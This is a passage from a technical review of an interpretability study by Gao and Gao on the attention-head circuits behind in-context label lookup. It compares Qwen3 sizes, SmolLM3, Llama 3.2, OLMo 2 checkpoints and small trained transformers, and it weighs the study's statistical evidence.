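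The distinction matters for persistence claims because finding a forced part in another model reveals almost nothing about training or size. For example, in one test Gao and Gao swapped the labels in a prompt, then copied the keys and values at the label positions, in every layer, into the original prompt. This reproduced the swapped answer exactly in all three models. But they also prove that this must happen in any transformer, even one with random weights, because the two prompts are identical everywhere else. Without that proof, the result would look like a perfect replication across three families.

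The claim that a fallback position is "forced" is also too broad. The experiments with gated attention showed that most softmax heads can do without a sink if a gate can close off their output. All three models in this study lack such a gate. That design may force the need for a fallback position, but the need isn't a property of transformers in general.

For the trained parts, Gao and Gao count a link in the circuit as replicated if the same intervention moves the answer in the same direction, the 95% interval excludes zero, and a matched control has no clear effect. They don't require effects of similar size, and the sizes differ by up to a factor of three. The rule is reasonable for deciding whether a link exists, but a link can pass it in two models and matter much more in one of them.

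### Three models from three developers

The three base models have between 3 and 4 billion parameters, so size explains little of the difference between them. They also differ in many other ways. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a model that was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens and has no position encoding in every fourth layer. The table compares this model with the other two. The last two rows come from tests on prompts with rare-word labels, in which Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty readers with those from a prompt with the opposite answer.

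| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers × heads per layer | 36 × 32 | 36 × 16 | 28 × 24 |
| Training tokens | 36T | 11.2T | Up to 9T |
| Main reader layers | 21–29 | 21–29 | 14–27 |
| Share of the change in answer carried by twenty readers | 60% | 105% | 45% |
| Share of that effect left when late layers can't respond | 36% | 37% | 127% |

All three models stored label and class separately, and all three had the readers and the brakes. Testing heads only one at a time would have missed the brakes in Llama, because none of the 288 heads that Gao and Gao tested individually changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. Removing the top 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

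The gate is much weaker in Llama than in Qwen. When no label in the prompt repeats, Qwen gives one of the labels 10% of the time and Llama does so 67% of the time. The two models also control the gate differently. In Llama, the heads that score highest on a standard induction test keep readers attending to the sink, and ablating those heads raised the margin by about one nat.

Other links are less certain. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels moved the gate direction as predicted in all three models but produced the predicted behaviour only in Qwen. Gao and Gao think these heads also carry other information in SmolLM3 and Llama. They also removed the gate direction from the readers' queries alone, which undid 12 to 46% of its effect in SmolLM3 and 37 to 79% in Llama. They give no intervals for these results, so it is hard to tell whether the lowest figure meets their own rule. Six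 of the 13 links in their summary have no result for Llama.

Llama also seems to lack the late relay. In Qwen and SmolLM3, holding the inputs of the last six layers at their original values removed nearly two thirds of the readers' effect, which means that much of the effect passes through those layers. In Llama the same test removed none of it, and Gao and Gao conclude that Llama's readers write to the logits directly. But Llama's readers extend to the last layer, while Qwen's main reader layers end six layers earlier. So the six layers held fixed in Llama overlap with its reader layers, and Llama may have no separate late stage to test.

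Another possible cause of both differences is that Meta made the 3B model by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which could have removed a relay or weakened a gate. The tokenizer could also matter, because the gate works by shifting attention away from the first token. Llama's tokenizer adds a special token there, whereas the first token in Qwen and SmolLM3 is an ordinary word. Running the same tests on Llama 3.1 8B would help separate these explanations, since pruning isn't the cause if that model's gate is weak too.

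Gao and Gao also tested whether the named heads were enough. At the end of the prompt, they kept only those heads and the late MLP blocks unchanged, and replaced every other head's output with its output on another prompt of the same kind. With arbitrary labels, this preserved or raised the average margin in every model, while keeping random sets of the same size lost much of it. But the sets are large, with 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads, 122 of SmolLM3's 576 and 163 of Llama's 672. Qwen's set began at 67 heads and grew as the researchers searched for what was missing. They had predicted that one search, in the last eight layers, would add at most ten heads, but it added 37.

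### Four sizes of Qwen3

To study size, Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time in the Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They counted a head as a reader if removing it lowered the margin and as a brake if removing it raised the margin, provided the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. They removed heads only at the end of the prompt, so the counts don't include writers.

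All four sizes were trained on the same amount of text, but their layouts differ. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the two smaller models have 28 layers of 16 heads each, and the two larger ones have 36 layers of 32. Gao and Gao tested roughly the upper half of each model, or 288 heads in each smaller model and 640 in each larger one. The margin in the table is an average over their four kinds of label (symbols, rare words, meaningful words and swapped meaningful words).

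| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers | 70 (24%) | 48 (17%) | 89 (14%) | 103 (16%) |
| Brakes | 13 (4.5%) | 13 (4.5%) | 56 (8.8%) | 32 (5.0%) |
| Sum of the readers' effects, in nats | 2.08 | 2.60 | 4.69 | 5.94 |
| Average margin, in nats | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Readers' effects divided by average margin | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

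The paper concludes that a bigger model spreads the lookup over more heads. The raw counts mostly support this, but the share of heads that are readers is highest in the smallest model. Between models with the same layout, the number of readers falls from 70 to 48 in the smaller pair and rises from 89 to 103 in the larger pair. The number of brakes stays at 13 in the smaller pair and falls from 56 to 32 in the larger. Gao and Gao had predicted that the brakes' total effect would rise with every step in size. The big increase in brakes comes between 1.7B and 4B, where the layout also changes. Apart from the 4B model, brakes make up about 5% of the tested heads at every size.

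Chance could also account for many of the brakes. The paper mentions no correction for testing so many heads. If no head had any effect, about 7 of 288 heads and 16 of 640 would still pass as brakes, which is at least half the number reported for every model except the 4B. Each size has only one training run, so the variation between runs is also unknown.

The readers' total effect is stronger evidence of growth, since it rises at every step, including within each layout. But from 0.6B to 8B it increases 2.9 times, while the average margin increases 3.9 times. Relative to the margin, the total effect is largest in the smallest model. It may have grown only because everything that affects the answer had a larger effect. The totals are also rough, because heads can compensate for each other, so the effect of removing several together isn't the sum of their separate effects.

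The gate was present at every size, and its effect showed no trend with size. Gao and Gao found each model's gate direction and added it to prompts in which no label repeated. The margin rose by 1.75 nats at 0.6B, 0.95 at 1.7B, 0.25 at 4B and 1.11 at 8B. They had predicted a clear effect at every size, but the interval at 4B included zero. Doubling the amount added gave a clear effect at 4B but no further increase at 8B, which they also hadn't predicted. Removing the direction from prompts with repeated labels lowered the margin at all four sizes.

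### Swapped labels and the strength of word meaning

The size series also addresses an older claim, made by Jerry Wei and colleagues in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), that the ability to follow reversed labels emerges with scale. The researchers gave models examples with reversed labels, such as positive reviews marked "negative". One large OpenAI model followed the reversed examples, and its accuracy by the ordinary meaning of the labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models mostly kept answering by the ordinary meaning.

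Gao and Gao ran each prompt with ordinary labels and again with the labels swapped, to split the margin into a part that follows the examples, $R$, and a part that follows the words' meaning, $P$. The margin is $R + P$ with ordinary labels and $R - P$ with swapped ones. To measure how much the brakes reduce $P$, they removed each brake separately and summed the resulting increases in $P$.

| In nats | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
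|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$, from the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| $P$, from word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin with swapped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Brakes' hold on word meaning | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |
| Brakes' hold divided by $P$ | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The smallest model has the readers, the brakes and a working gate, but the effects of the examples and the word meanings cancel out. As the models grow, $R$ comes to outweigh the opposing effect. This is the most useful result in the size series because it shows how a behaviour could seem to appear at some size without any new component.

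Gao and Gao's explanation for the shift is weaker. They single out the brakes' hold on word meaning as the quantity that rises with the swapped-label margin. But they tested only four sizes, and $R$, $P$ and the readers' total effect also rise at every step. Two thirds of the increase in the margin comes between 4B and 8B, where the brakes' hold grows by only 12%. The hold doesn't grow at all relative to $P$. The brakes seem to offset a similar proportion of the word-meaning effect at every size, while the influence of the examples increases faster.

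The 4B and 8B models have the same number of layers and heads, so neither can explain that last step. But the 8B model is wider, has half as many training tokens per parameter, and, unlike the 4B model, doesn't reuse its embedding matrix for the output. Any of these differences could explain it.

Model size alone predicts this behaviour poorly across families. In the 2023 experiments, none of the four GPT-3 models scored below chance with fully reversed labels, even though Wei and colleagues assumed the largest had 175 billion parameters. They classed all four as "small" because of this result. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3 model, yet on average it favours the label that the swapped examples support. The prompts and scoring differ between the studies, but such a large difference in size suggests that training matters a great deal.

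Gao and Gao suggest that other abilities which seem to emerge with scale may also come from changes in the strength of existing parts. That is plausible for abilities that small models have in a weak form. But their size series stops at 8 billion parameters, and nobody has tested this circuit in a model ten or a hundred times larger.

### Heads with the same numbers in different models

Gao and Gao searched each Qwen3 model separately and found that some of the models have readers and brakes in the same positions, which they hadn't predicted. The 4B and 8B models have the same five strongest readers and the same five strongest brakes, by layer and head number. These readers include head 11 of layer 29 and head 0 of layer 28. The 0.6B and 1.7B models share nine reader positions and their two strongest brakes, each of which is head 7 in its layer.

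Luck can't explain how well the strongest heads match. If the top five readers in each of the larger models were drawn at random from 640 heads, the chance of a complete match would be far below one in a billion. The nine shared readers in the smaller models are weaker evidence. The paper doesn't report how much of each list was compared, and two random lists of 70 and 48 heads out of 288 would share about twelve.

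Gao and Gao can't tell whether the cause is initialisation, data order or something about the task. The task could explain why a reader forms at a certain depth, but not why it is head 11 rather than head 12, because nothing in the task distinguishes the two. A shared order of training text couldn't explain this either, unless the models' weights already correspond in some way. The remaining explanations are that the models had related starting weights or that the developer built one model from another. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't describe building one model from another during pretraining. In experiments by Fittschen and colleagues, identical starting weights weren't enough to fix the positions of induction heads, though those runs differed in tokenizer and data order.

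If one model inherited its heads from another, as Llama 3.2 1B almost certainly did, the two models aren't independent evidence in the size series. A researcher could check this with little compute by comparing the attention patterns of all same-numbered heads in the 4B and 8B models with those of randomly paired heads from the same layers. If the match extends to heads that have nothing to do with labels, the models' weights are probably related.

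### The same heads after tuning

For the tuned version of Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao reused the 189 heads from the base model without searching again. With arbitrary labels, these heads alone kept at least the full average margin, while a random set of the same size lost much of it. The base model's gate direction also carried over without adjustment.

The main change was in strength. With meaningful labels, $R$ rose from 2.87 to 7.30 nats and $P$ from 2.52 to 6.75. Gao and Gao had predicted that only $P$ would rise. The 189 heads alone preserved 79% of the larger $R$. The extra strength seems specific to meaningful words, rather than a result of tuning making all the model's predictions more confident. Removing the 189 heads caused a loss of about 0.6 nats with symbol labels and 1.0 with rare words, close to the loss from removing every head in the base model.

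The paper describes tuning as adding braking, because removing a group of heads outside the named set raised $P$ by 4.9 nats in the tuned model, compared with about 2 in the base model. As a share of $P$, though, the increase was 73% after tuning and roughly 80% before, so the braking grew no faster than the effect it opposes. The base and tuned pair also doesn't reproduce the 2023 experiments, in which tuning made PaLM models worse at following reversed labels. In Qwen3-4B, the margin with swapped labels rose slightly after tuning, from 0.35 to 0.55.

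To test where the brakes come from in a more controlled way, Gao and Gao trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA for 400 steps, once on prompts with many examples and once on prompts with few. They expected training on many examples to strengthen the brakes, because a bias towards recent labels does more harm in long lists. After training, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the many-example model and 1.44 in the few-example model, about the same as before. The readers changed instead, and removing them lowered the margin about three times as much as before in both models.

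### The order of emergence in OLMo 2

In the OLMo 2 checkpoints, Gao and Gao saw copying appear first, then withholding labels, then looking them up by class. They argue that this order follows from how the parts depend on each other. That is convincing for copying coming first, since a gate that withholds labels has no use until there is something to copy. It is less convincing for the order of the last two steps, because their own models trained from scratch show that a lookup can work without a gate.

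It is hard to blame size alone for OLMo 2 1B's failure to learn the lookup, because the smaller Qwen3-0.6B has readers and can do the task, at least with twelve examples. Qwen3-0.6B also trained on nine times as much text, and the OLMo test used only four examples, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Pythia-1.4B was at chance at all six checkpoints that Gao and Gao tried, so it provides no evidence about the order.

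The effect of the heads that detect repeated labels also changed during training. When no label repeated, removing these heads from the finished OLMo 2 1B raised the rate at which it gave a label from 17% to 73%. Removing them from the 7B model also raised this rate early in training, but by the end the model behaved like Qwen. Someone who compared only the two finished OLMo models would see opposite effects and might attribute the difference to size, even though the 7B model had earlier shown the same effect as the 1B.

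### A gate that depends on the training data

To find out why a model would form a gate, Gao and Gao trained four-layer transformers with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. They kept the architecture fixed and changed the training prompts.

| Training prompts | Runs that learned the task | Margin when a label repeats | Margin when none repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels only, or a mix in which the examples always predict the answer | 6 of 6 | 8.8–10.7 | 8.8–10.7 |
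| A mix in which unrepeated labels never predict the answer | 4 of 5 | 8.7–9.1 | 1.8–2.3 |

The writers' stored information and the readers appeared under every kind of training. A gate appeared only in the last row, where using a label that hadn't repeated always gave the wrong answer. In the other runs, a lookup was always worth making, so training didn't push the model to learn when to avoid one.

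The low margins in the last row are to be expected, since a model can't do well on unpredictable answers by being confident. The better evidence is that a single direction carried part of the signal. Adding or subtracting it could open the lookup in two runs and close it in two, with one run responding both ways. A fourth run showed no clear response. Most runs with a gate trained for 80,000 steps, twice as long as the others. The extra training can't explain the difference in margins, because one run with a gate stopped at 40,000 steps and showed it too. But that was the run with no clear response to steering, so the single direction may need longer training to form.

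Gao and Gao suggest that pretrained models have a gate for a similar reason: ordinary text contains many lists whose labels don't reliably predict what comes next. If so, differences in training text could explain why the gate is weaker in Llama than in Qwen. Testing that would require training two larger models on corpora that differ only in how often the labels in such lists fail to predict what follows, while controlling for Llama's pruning and special first token.
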